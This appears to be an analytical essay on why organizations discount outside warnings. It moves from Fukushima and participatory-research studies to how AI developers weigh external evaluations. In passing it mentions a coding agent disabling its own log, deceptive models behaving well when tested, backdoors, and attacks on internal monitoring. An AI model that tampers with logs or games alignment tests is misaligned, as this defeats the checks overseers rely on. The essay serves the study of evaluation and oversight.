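Each earthquake would break only about a quarter of the trench, so the Headquarters estimated a chance of about 6% for any particular stretch, including the one off Fukushima. Some seismologists doubted that these earthquakes could happen everywhere along the trench. In 2003 the Headquarters rated its confidence in the location and the probability as C, or fairly low, on a scale from A to D.

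The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. When the government told power companies to recheck the earthquake safety of their plants, TEPCO's civil engineers concluded that they had to consider the government's 2002 long-term earthquake evaluation. In March 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary used that evaluation to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the site. The main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 meters above sea level, and the company had been planning for a wave of about 6 meters.

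The engineers presented the result that June to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive. A seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. On July 31 Muto decided that TEPCO would ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and would keep using the society's existing method in the meantime. TEPCO had built no protection against a wave of that height when a magnitude 9 earthquake, far stronger than the one in the evaluation, struck on March 11, 2011. The tsunami flooded the plant to a height of roughly 15 meters and knocked out its power, and three reactors melted down.

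This case mixes internal and external assessment. The 15.7-meter estimate came from TEPCO's own group, but the assumption behind it came from the government. Muto doubted that assumption and turned to another outside body, whose tsunami committee included many power company employees. He may have trusted those experts more because they were closer to the industry, or because he expected their answer to require less spending. There were also real scientific doubts about the evaluation, so asking for further study was not unreasonable in itself.

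Doing so little while the study went on is harder to defend. The Headquarters' 6% works out to about one earthquake off Fukushima every 530 years. An executive who thought the evaluation had only a 10% chance of being right should still have expected one every 5,300 years. A common international goal for existing reactors is to limit severe core damage to at most once in 10,000 years of operation. The comparison is rough, because 15.7 meters was the result for an especially unfavorable earthquake and most would have sent a smaller wave. But it shows that someone can seriously doubt a warning and still have a duty to prepare for it. Japan Atomic Power, which runs the Tokai No. 2 plant farther south, used the same evaluation and responded with an embankment and waterproofing, which cost much less than a seawall.

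Japanese courts have disagreed about how seriously TEPCO and its regulator should have taken the evaluation. In early 2021, two panels of the Tokyo High Court reached opposite conclusions about the government's liability within a month of each other. The most important later rulings and the first criminal verdict are below.

| Court | Case | Result | Treatment of the 2002 evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
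| Tokyo District Court, September 2019 | Criminal trial of three former executives | Acquitted | Not reliable enough to require a shutdown |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | Residents against the government | Government not liable | Left its reliability undecided |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Shareholders against former executives | Four executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen | Reliable enough to require precautions |
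| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Final criminal appeal | Acquittals of the two surviving executives stand | Not enough to make such a tsunami a realistic prospect |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Appeal in the shareholders' case | Executives not liable | Not enough to create a duty to act |

Some of these rulings conflict less than they seem to. A criminal conviction requires stronger proof than awarding damages, and the criminal case depended on whether the executives should have stopped running the plant, a much more drastic step than waterproofing it. In 2022 the Supreme Court's majority avoided the question of reliability by finding that a seawall designed for the calculated tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one, which was larger and came from a different direction.

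The two rulings in the shareholders' case conflict. The district court accepted that Muto could reasonably ask for another study, but found it unreasonable to leave the plant without interim protection such as waterproofing. The high court thought the evaluation was too uncertain to oblige the executives to act. The courts disagreed even though both knew the outcome and had years to examine the evidence, so it isn't surprising that executives and engineers disagreed in 2008.

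### Routine recommendations and rare warnings

The NTSB usually asks for a specific action, such as a new inspection procedure, and can check whether the recipient has taken it. The Headquarters gave TEPCO a probability, which left the company to work out what to do and allowed it to ask for more research. Ignoring a warning like this will also probably appear to have been right, because if an earthquake happens on average once in 530 years, the chance of one during an executive's five years in the job is only about 1%.

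A success rate counts every recommendation equally, so an organization can accept nearly all of them and still reject the one that would have prevented a catastrophe. The high rates at GAO and the NTSB are therefore more relevant to recommendations to fix specific faults in an AI model than to advice against releasing it. Both agencies also pursue each recommendation for years, whereas a developer may decide on a release within days.

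The Shuttle and Fukushima are just as unrepresentative in the other direction because, like the best-known intelligence failures, they are famous because they ended in disaster. Suppose 100 plants each get a warning of an event with a 6% chance of happening in 30 years, and half of them take precautions that work. About three of the 50 that did nothing will have a disaster, and none of the 50 that took precautions will. Somebody who studied only the disasters would find that every plant had ignored its warning, and would miss both the 50 plants that listened and the 47 that ignored a warning and came to no harm. To learn how often organizations dismiss such warnings, researchers would have to list the warnings before anyone knew which would come true.

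## Whether taking part in producing evidence makes organizations use it

TEPCO's civil engineers chose to use the government's earthquake evaluation, and they took the resulting tsunami estimate seriously. Muto, who decided what to do about the estimate, received it only once it was finished. Many consultants and planners would call it a mistake not to have involved him earlier, because they believe people are more likely to use an analysis they helped to make.

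The evidence is mixed on whether organizations are more likely to use findings they helped produce. People who take part in joint analyses generally report that they learned something and felt committed to the conclusions, but few studies checked what they did afterward. In the best study that did check, American city departments adopted only about a quarter of the ideas they had helped to test.

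Helping to produce an analysis could make people more likely to use it, for three reasons. Suppose a developer's engineers help an outside evaluator design the test in which the coding agent switched off its log. The engineers might understand the result better because they know how the test worked. The test might also be more relevant to the company's decision, because the engineers could tell the evaluator which version of the agent the company planned to release. Or the engineers might grow attached to the test because they helped design it.

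These explanations predict different things. If understanding matters most, a thorough briefing afterward should work nearly as well as taking part. If fit matters most, colleagues who did not take part should find the result as useful as those who did. Attachment should affect only the people who did the work, and it should affect them even if the test is bad.

### Attachment to one's own work

The clearest evidence of attachment comes from experiments with cheap objects. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) had people assemble storage boxes, fold origami or build small Lego sets, then bid real money for them.

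| What people bid on | Average bid |
|---|---|
| A storage box they had assembled | $0.78 |
| An identical box that came assembled | $0.48 |
| Origami they had folded | $0.23 |
| The same origami, when other people bid | $0.05 |
| Experts' origami, when other people bid | $0.27 |
| A Lego set they had built | $0.84 |
| A Lego set their partner had built | $0.42 |

The builders seem to have believed their work was valuable. In a small follow-up, 14 students bid an average of $0.19 for origami cranes they had folded, and they expected other students to bid $0.21. A developer's staff could similarly overrate a test they helped design and expect outsiders to find it convincing.

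The effect depended on people completing the object and leaving it intact. People who built a Lego set and then took it apart didn't bid significantly more for it than for their partner's. In another experiment, people who finished a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while people stopped two steps from the end bid $0.59. An unfinished box is also a slightly worse product, though finishing it would have taken little effort. Engineers who comment on an evaluator's plan but never see the completed test may therefore feel little attachment to it.

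These were small experiments with objects worth less than a few dollars, and nobody had to make a difficult decision based on what they had built. Norton and colleagues also suspected that attachment weakens when many people share the work, as they usually do in an AI evaluation. But the experiments do show that people can value something more because they made it, even when it is no better. This could also look like a not-invented-here attitude, since people who overrate their own work will tend to find other people's work disappointing.

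### Scenario exercises and strategy games

In scenario planning, people imagine several different futures and work out what they would do in each. The exercise is participatory when the people who will have to act, or live with the results, help write the scenarios. Researchers have described many such exercises but have seldom measured their effect on decisions. *Participatory scenario planning in place-based social-ecological research* (Elisa Oteros-Rozas and colleagues, 2015) compares 23 local exercises that the researchers had run themselves, and relies largely on perceived outcomes.

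The Dutch health department set up a committee of dentists, dental hygienists, economists and people from dental care institutions to develop scenarios for dental care. Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom report in *Group Model Building* that the project treated the members' commitment to the results as partial support for its conclusions. This confuses commitment with evidence, since people can be committed to a forecast because they spent months on it, whether or not it is any good.

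The US Coast Guard has run scenario exercises since the late 1990s, first as Long View and later as Evergreen. J. Peter Scoblic's *Strategic Foresight as Dynamic Capability* (2020), which draws on interviews and documents, credits them with helping the service adapt to new demands, including its much larger security role after September 11, 2001. Repeating the exercise for two decades probably gave many officers practice in thinking through scenarios. But the attacks would have forced the Coast Guard to change anyway, and we can't observe how it would have adapted without the exercises. People who remember an exercise after a crisis may also give it too much credit.

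Intelligence Rising is a strategy game in which players act for governments and companies racing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years, such as how readily players fell into a race. These observations can suggest how a conflict might develop, but they don't show whether officials or executives who played made different decisions at work afterward. To test that, researchers would have to invite a random subset of a group of officials to play, then compare the later plans of those invited with the plans of the rest.

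Even if an exercise influences its participants, it may mislead them. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, French defense officials took part in wargames that supported their mistaken belief that a full invasion was unlikely. They might have found it easier to doubt the same conclusion in someone else's report.

### Building a model together

Group model building has a larger body of research. A facilitator helps the people who face a problem to build a model of it, either a diagram or a computer simulation of how its causes affect one another over time. *On Evaluating the Performance of Problem Structuring Methods* (Rouwette, Vennix and Felling, 2009) describes its use at the Dutch transport department, which was worried about the shrinking number of merchant ships registered in the Netherlands. The parts of the department responsible for ports, North Sea traffic and the fleet had very different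 goals, and their representatives were at first unwilling to support more subsidies for the fleet. As they built the model, they saw that the size of the fleet affected the other two areas in ways they hadn't expected, and afterward they all agreed to continue the funding.

This looks like better understanding, and it took each person only about 12 hours of meetings and workbooks. But a clear memo about the same connections, or three long meetings without a model, might have persuaded them too.

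Most of the research on group model-building relies on clients' own accounts. Akkermans and Vennix assessed six projects in *Clients' opinions on group model-building* and noted that little was known about the method's effectiveness beyond anecdotes and consultants' statements that it worked. *Group model building effectiveness* (2002) reviewed 107 cases and found that researchers had assessed and reported them in widely varying ways. In a preliminary version of that review, Rouwette and colleagues covered 81 cases. Researchers had described the results of 67 in words, mostly without a comparison group, and had used numerical measures in only 14. More than three quarters of the studies relied largely on what clients said individually or in group discussions.

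Researchers reported measurable changes to the organization or system in 33 of the 81 cases, and observable changes in participants' behavior in 21. Neither figure is a success rate, because researchers chose which outcomes to mention and few reported negative results. A consultant and a client who have spent months on a project both have a reason to call it a success, and consulting firms may keep some projects confidential.

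Clients also took part less than the name "group model building" suggests. Of 52 projects that built a numerical model with people other than students, only 31 were explicitly reported to have involved clients in turning the diagram into equations. In nine of those, consultants wrote the equations and then showed them to the clients, who could suggest changes. If attachment depends on doing the work, these clients may have felt much more attached to the diagram than to the model's numbers.

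Later studies were better. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987, including some controlled experiments. They found evidence that group model building affects participants' behavior and learning, and some evidence that it improves communication and agreement more than ordinary facilitation does. Nobody had compared it with other methods of structuring a problem. They wanted researchers to study more real organizations and to use objective measures as well as surveys.

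Some specialists think experiments are the wrong way to judge the method. Colin Eden argued that each project is unique and that a controlled experiment removes much of what makes the method work, including the complicated situation it is meant for. Paul Finlay replied that even complicated situations have regularities, and that the usual case studies don't separate the effects of the method from those of the facilitator and the setting. Finlay's objection matters more here, because an organization deciding whether to spend 12 hours of each manager's time on a model needs to know what those managers would do if they read a report instead.

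Agreement in a workshop may also not lead to action, because participants may lack the power to act. Rouwette and colleagues adapt a theory from social psychology in which people's intentions depend on their own attitude, what they think others expect of them, and whether they believe they can carry out an action. An engineer could leave a joint exercise convinced that the agent's log needs repair but have no say in the release date.

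### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Research on environmental assessments suggests another reason taking part might help. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues compared efforts to connect science with decisions and argued that information is more likely to influence action when the people concerned see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it is relevant to a decision they have to make, credible if it rests on adequate evidence and argument, and legitimate if the people who produced it were unbiased and treated different values and interests fairly.

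Involving decision-makers can make an assessment more salient, because they can ask for what they need, and can make it seem more legitimate to them, because they had a say. But Cash and colleagues warned that efforts to improve one of these qualities can damage another. If a developer helps choose the tests, its managers may find the results more relevant and fair, but the public may trust the results less.

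This framework is useful for thinking about why people ignore a report, but it is based on case studies and doesn't measure how much each quality matters. It also doesn't address what happens when an assessment has all three qualities but the organization has no routine for using it.

### Trials that city departments helped to run

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied a similar situation. Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services, ran trials with American cities. In a typical trial, some residents with unpaid traffic fines got the city's usual letter and others got a simpler one, and the team compared how many paid. City staff helped design each new message. The city's lawyers and communications staff could object before the trial began, so most legal and political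 obstacles were resolved before anyone saw the results.

DellaVigna and colleagues then spent a year asking 67 departments in 30 cities what they had done since the trials. The departments adopted a tested message after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. At least one new message did better than the comparison in 78% of the trials, and in 45% the improvement was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would seldom produce one so large.

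| Trials compared | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| No improvement; improvement not significant; significant improvement | 25%; 25%; 30% |
| Smallest, middle and largest third of effects | 17%; 28%; 38% |
| Smaller cities; larger cities | 22%; 32% |
| City not certified as "data-driven"; certified | 24%; 30% |
| Original staff gone; at least one still there | 19%; 33% |
| New message; change to a message the city already sent | 12%; 67% |

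Only the last difference was statistically significant. It remained about as large when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, and it was similar for online and paper messages, so postage costs don't explain it. The gap was 55 percentage points, whereas researchers and practitioners who hadn't yet seen the results had predicted 11 on average.

The likely explanation is that a city that already mails a letter every year has staff and a schedule for it, and only has to change the wording. A letter invented for a trial has nobody responsible for sending it again. When departments failed to adopt a new message, they nearly always sent nothing. Departments that already had a letter paid much more attention to the evidence, adopting 90% of the changes that produced significant improvements and 45% of the others.

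Lack of understanding probably wasn't the main problem. Of the 15 staff contacts who mentioned the results years later, 14 remembered them correctly, although people who remembered less may have kept quiet. The trials also fit the departments' work well, since each concerned a service the department provided. Departments that still had an original staff member adopted more often, which would fit the attachment explanation, but the 14-point difference could be due to chance. It shrank to 7 points after adjusting for other factors and disappeared in comparisons within cities.

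Every department in the study helped produce the evidence, so the study can't show that taking part made no difference. Departments that only received the same results by email might have adopted even fewer of them, perhaps 10%. The study does show that helping to produce good evidence is often not enough to make an organization act on it, even when the change is cheap and uncontroversial.

Some trials may also have had benefits beyond the messages they tested. After 22% of the trials, staff reported that the city had used similar ideas in other messages or had run more trials of its own. One department stopped texting people about hearings but began sending similar texts about citations. This evidence is less systematic than the main measure because DellaVigna and colleagues recorded these changes only when staff happened to mention them.

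City officials said that making successful messages a priority for decision-makers would help most with adopting them, and they ranked reminders and stronger evidence last. One official explained that if a manager doesn't expect employees to do this work, "it falls off their priority list." Officials might prefer to blame their bosses, but the explanation fits the large gap in adoption between old and new messages. The intelligence community's prediction market had a similar problem. Its forecasts were accurate, but no senior official demanded them.

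This suggests that an AI developer is much more likely to adopt an outside improvement to a test it already runs before every release than an entirely new test, even if its engineers helped design both. Insiders may propose changes to existing tests more often than outsiders do, so a researcher comparing the uptake of internal and external findings would have to account for that difference. Otherwise, the higher uptake of internal findings could make it look as if the company discounts findings because they come from outside.

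### Mayors who took no part in the research

If leaders had to take part in producing evidence before they would use it, they would rarely act on research from elsewhere. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested this with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention. They randomly selected 881 and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters for taxpayers. An instructor presented studies from other places, described which features of a letter worked, took questions and handed out a short summary. About 38% of the invited mayors attended.

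Surveyors phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. Among those whose mayors had not been invited, 32% sent reminders. Attending the session raised the rate by about 10 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 21 points. Tax officials and mayors gave similar answers, so the increase probably isn't due to mayors trying to please the researchers. Since most invited mayors did not attend, sending an invitation raised the rate by only about 4 points.

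The session also made mayors' beliefs about the letters more accurate, as well as those of tax officials who had not necessarily attended. So explaining research well can have some of the effects people expect from participation. Hjort and colleagues couldn't rule out that some mayors simply learned that such letters existed, or that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues measured how far research changed the beliefs of 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, about programs for young children. Officials estimated how much such a program would raise test scores in their own municipality, saw the result of a study from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States, and estimated again. On average, they moved their estimates about 32% of the way toward the study's result, a little less than the 39% in laboratory studies of advice.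 About a quarter didn't change their estimates at all.

The officials gave similar weight to studies from richer and poorer countries and showed little sign of resisting bad news about the program. This is mildly encouraging for outside evaluators, but it doesn't test source discounting, because there was no comparable Brazilian study to show whether the officials would have given more weight to research from their own country. They also had little to lose by changing an estimate on a tablet.

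The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the increase was much smaller than the difference in size warranted. Of the two studies from developing countries, the larger had about 11 times as many participants. Under simple assumptions, officials should have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. Helping to run a study might teach people why a large sample matters, though neither experiment tested that.

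These studies don't show that organizations are more likely to adopt findings from outside research than from research they helped produce, because the results aren't comparable. The 27% in the American cities is the share of trials that led to adoption, while the 10 points in Brazil is an increase over municipalities that were already sending reminders at a fairly high rate. The cities were also making different decisions.

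Existing routines may have mattered in Brazil as well. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed the data and estimated that the session had a persuasion rate of 42% in municipalities that already sent a letter and 3% in others. But the 42% estimate is very uncertain, and a model without this difference also fits the data well.

### What taking part costs in independence

Managers who help with an outside assessment could give it more weight and still end up less well informed than if they had not taken part. Suppose a manager and an outsider are equally accurate. If their errors are independent and the manager gives the outsider's estimate a weight of 0.27, as Yaniv's students did, the manager's typical error falls by 22%. Working together might raise the weight to 0.5, but if shared assumptions also gave their errors a correlation of 0.5, the error would fall by only 13%.

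The break-even point is easy to find. With equal weights and a correlation of *r*, the variance of the final estimate, as a share of the manager's original variance, is

0.5² + 0.5² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × *r* = 0.5 + 0.5*r*

With a weight of 0.27 and independent errors, the manager's expected squared error is about 0.61 times that of a single estimate (0.73² + 0.27²). Working together therefore improves the manager's accuracy only if the correlation between the errors stays below about 0.21.

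This calculation is too pessimistic if joint work also makes the outsider more accurate. An evaluator who would otherwise have to imitate the company's logging system could avoid serious mistakes by talking to the engineers who built the real one. An outsider who already relies entirely on the developer's data also has less independence to lose.

An embedded outside evaluator who spends months building a test with a developer's staff may grow attached to the test and overrate it, just as the staff may. Neither would need to be dishonest.

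How much independence an evaluator gives up depends on which part of the work it shares. Engineers who explain how the log works can prevent errors without influencing the evaluator's conclusions. If managers say in advance which result would make them delay the release, the test is more likely to be relevant to their decision. Letting managers help judge whether the agent passed is much riskier, because they could then remove an unwelcome finding instead of discounting it later.

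## When giving outside assessments less weight is justified

An evaluator that keeps its distance from a developer protects its independence but learns less about the model. Outsiders usually see only part of the system, for a short time, and some have conflicts of interest. Developers can therefore make a reasonable case for trusting their own assessments more. That case is stronger when outsiders found nothing wrong than when they reported a specific fault, which a developer has the most reason to want to dismiss.

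### What outsiders can see

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three overall levels of access.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "Black-box": evaluators send prompts and read the answers and reasoning, including from versions without safety training | "Grey-box": they can also retrain the model on their own data and see the probability of each possible next word | "White-box": they can also inspect and alter the model's internal workings |
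| Information | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with much greater abilities | Cases where the release depends on the result |

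Black-box evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they may miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular input. Retraining the model helps evaluators find out whether it lacks a dangerous ability or has merely learned to refuse.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a proprietary model, though they relied on public documents and could have missed confidential arrangements. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. That was generous by past standards, but access to the model itself was still mostly black-box.

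Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access because a deceptive model that recognizes a test could behave well until its release. On its research page, Apollo acknowledges that developers have "substantially more context and expertise" for investigating their own training runs than outsiders could build up. But it adds that studying how scheming emerges takes different skills from building models, and that an outside group can use those skills at several companies. An outsider's assessment could therefore deserve little weight on how a model was trained but a lot on whether it is deceptive.

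### How long outsiders get

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for most outside evaluations to get at least 20 business days. Evaluators often get much less, as Charnock and colleagues found for two Claude models in 2025. METR gives more recent evaluation periods on its *Updates* page and in its reports, including its assessment of internal models at four developers.

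| Outside assessment | Time |
|---|---|
| Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less than a week |
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days |
| METR, attacks on Anthropic's internal monitoring | 3 weeks |
| METR and Redwood Research employees, attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring | 3 weeks |
| METR, agents inside four developers | 4 weeks |
| METR, Anthropic's research speed | More than 11 weeks |

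The two shortest periods were for new models awaiting release. The longer ones were for subjects with no launch date, so the improvement since 2025 may be smaller than it looks for pre-release assessments, where time matters most.

Short tests can mislead because evaluators have too little time to draw out what the model can do. A model might fail a hacking task only because the evaluator gave it clumsy instructions or poor tools. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build software to help the model or rerun failed tests. They tend to find only the obvious problems.

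Shortening a test affects clean results and alarms differently. If a committee puts the chance of log tampering at 10%, a clean result from a test that catches 80% of real faults and gives a false alarm 10% of the time should lower the estimate to about 2%. A clean result from a five-day version that catches only 40% of faults should lower it only to about 7%.

An alarm from the five-day test should still raise the estimate to about 31%, compared with 47% for the longer test. If the evaluators can demonstrate the fault, so that false alarms happen only 1% of the time, the estimate should rise to 82% after the five-day test and 90% after the longer one. When the company's own engineers can reproduce a fault, the evaluators' lack of time is a poor reason to doubt it, though it is still a good reason to doubt that a model is safe because outsiders found nothing.

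Rushed evaluators can also raise false alarms, for instance by misreading a broken test, so some doubt is reasonable when nobody has reproduced the alarm.

The version tested also limits what an outside assessment can show. Outsiders who test an early snapshot may find faults that later training removes, as Anthropic argued about Apollo's results for Claude Opus 4. If they wait for the final version, they have little time to test it and still can't see how training produced its behavior. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on alignment tests. Outsiders who find no faults in the final version can't rule this out from that result alone.

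Testing only the final version also misses the period when a developer's staff are already using the model. METR gave this in January 2025 as a reason that tests before public release are not enough. UK AISI has suggested testing at intervals instead, such as when a model in training beats the best earlier scores or when a released model gets new tools. A developer's own staff can follow the model through all of these stages, which is probably their greatest advantage over outsiders at the moment.

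### Who decides how much outsiders see

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments complement internal ones but do not replace them, and its reasons are mostly sound. Internal teams know their systems, outside methods vary in quality, and few organizations can do this work rigorously and securely. Without common technical standards, it is also hard to compare evaluators' results. The Forum represents developers, who benefit from keeping the final say, but evaluators agree with much of what it says here.

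The Forum's position leaves open how much weight an outside finding deserves. Even an outsider whose typical error is twice the developer's can deserve one fifth of the weight when their estimates are combined. The Forum itself expects outsiders to find some risks that internal tests miss.

Developers also have security reasons to limit access. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who see word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and design, and those who work with several companies could carry know-how between them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent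 more on security.

A developer could reasonably want to see those improvements before sharing its most valuable secrets. But OpenAI's security lapses suggest that keeping information inside a company doesn't guarantee its safety either. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of the risk by letting evaluators work through controlled connections, without handing over the model itself.

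Limited access can justify giving an outside assessment less weight, but the developer controls that access. Suppose the release committee gives evaluators five days when it could easily have given them twenty, and then doubts their report because they had only five. The doubt may be correct, given the report in front of the committee, but the committee caused the weakness. If it did so to protect Monday's release, the motivated part of its decision was setting the time limit, before anyone wrote the report.

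### Is METR independent enough?

Critics also argue that some outsiders are too close to the companies they assess. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not fill that role.

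Part of the evidence came from METR, which had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argued that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw. METR had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. METR refused cash from AI companies but accepted free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. $10 million of its recent funding came from a RAND program paid for by Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspected that the charity had intended the money for METR from the start, but could not prove it.

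Finally, Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked. A bank can't dismiss its regulator.

METR's ties to OpenAI have also drawn attention. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

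The problem extends beyond METR. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes shared funders and frequent job moves among the twelve organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum has an independence standard, but in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

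METR's defenders have reasonable answers to some of these concerns. METR is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at AI developers are well suited to evaluating models. Excluding everyone with such ties could leave evaluators who are independent but not very good. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it, although it wrote those criteria itself. METR also secured about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, which should let it hire more people.

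METR had been more modest than Amodei about the comparison with regulators. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier METR statement that it had not intended to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability." Cotra, again speaking for herself, not METR, wrote nine days after Gyges that the science was too immature for much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing." She wanted companies to publish the evidence so people would not have to rely on anyone's private judgment. This partly concedes the critics' point.

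METR's conduct is a better answer. In May 2026, METR published its view that Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it found that Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning threshold. An evaluator determined to please Anthropic would have avoided both statements. Still, METR has agreed each time so far that the overall risk was low, so nobody knows whether it would publish the opposite conclusion about people its staff know well. The objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's access also remains unanswered.

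Even if the critics are right, their argument gives Anthropic no reason to dismiss METR's objections. Suppose an evaluator runs the good test but suppresses 30% of its alarms to stay on friendly terms. The chance of a published alarm falls from 80% to 56% if the fault is real, and from 10% to 7% if it isn't. An alarm is still eight times as likely with the fault as without it, so it should raise the committee's estimate of the chance of a fault from 10% to 47%. A clean report should lower that estimate only to 5%, rather than the roughly 2% it would reach without the suppression.

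French officials had the opposite worry about American warnings on Ukraine, suspecting a hidden motive for raising the alarm. Some critics suspect AI evaluators of a similar bias, and Curi reports complaints about their ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much of the work on AI catastrophe. People from that movement might accept alarming results too readily, which would justify some doubt about their warnings. But evaluators' friendship with developers would bias them toward reassurance, so a developer that complains only of alarmism while benefiting from that friendship is probably choosing the complaint that suits it.

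### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on employees being willing to explain things to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that was partly about communication with METR.

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI told the newspaper that an investigation had found the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." OpenAI did not say what the information was. After the researchers published a letter about their dismissal, the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

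The researchers dispute this. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

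Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth without knowing what the researchers shared.

The episode isn't evidence that OpenAI gave METR's findings too little weight. METR had published its report on the attack in late August, and it published the results of the three-week exercise on OpenAI's monitoring in October, so the two organizations were still working together. The episode is more likely to limit what evaluators learn. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If employees now tell METR less, its next report will be less well informed, and OpenAI will have a better reason to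 discount it.

### When doubt suits the developer

A developer usually gains from a finding of low risk because it can release the model on time, add fewer safeguards and reassure customers and investors. It also has reasons to want to know about risks, since an accident could hurt it far more than a delay. Anthropic, for example, rebuilt a safeguard after outsiders broke it. But delaying a release means accepting a certain, immediate loss to avoid an accident that might never happen.

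This incentive affects what companies show the public as well as what they believe. Charnock and colleagues note that developers increasingly cite outside evaluations as evidence that their models are safe enough to release. The paper also describes cases in which developers reported only the results of tests run with safeguards on, which makes a model seem less dangerous than it would be if somebody bypassed them.

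Short tests are better at finding faults than at ruling them out, so a careful developer would be especially cautious when evaluators find no problems in a hurried evaluation. If a developer welcomes such results but complains about the hurry when evaluators do find something, that suggests its discounting is motivated by self-interest.

Anthropic handled an outside assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fairly well, though this is only one small test. Apollo had less than a week with the model and found low rates of deception, but it was concerned that the model might have recognized the tests. Anthropic included that concern in its system card, although a company that mainly wanted to reassure people would have preferred to leave it out. The system card doesn't show how much weight the people who approved the release gave the concern.

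### What each explanation predicts

The three kinds of discounting make different predictions, but the public record tests them unevenly.

| Explanation | Prediction | Closest evidence from AI developers | Does it test the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source discounting | The same finding gets more weight if insiders co-author it | Anthropic retrained Claude Opus 4 after its staff and Apollo found the same problem | No, because nobody knows how it would have treated Apollo's finding alone |
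| Justified discounting | Outside findings get more weight as access improves | METR's access to Anthropic grew between 2025 and late 2026 | Barely, because the subjects and the stakes changed too |
| Motivated discounting | Only unwelcome findings lose weight, whether they come from inside or outside | OpenAI trusted a favorable trial of GPT-4o over its own testers' doubts | Partly, for insiders |

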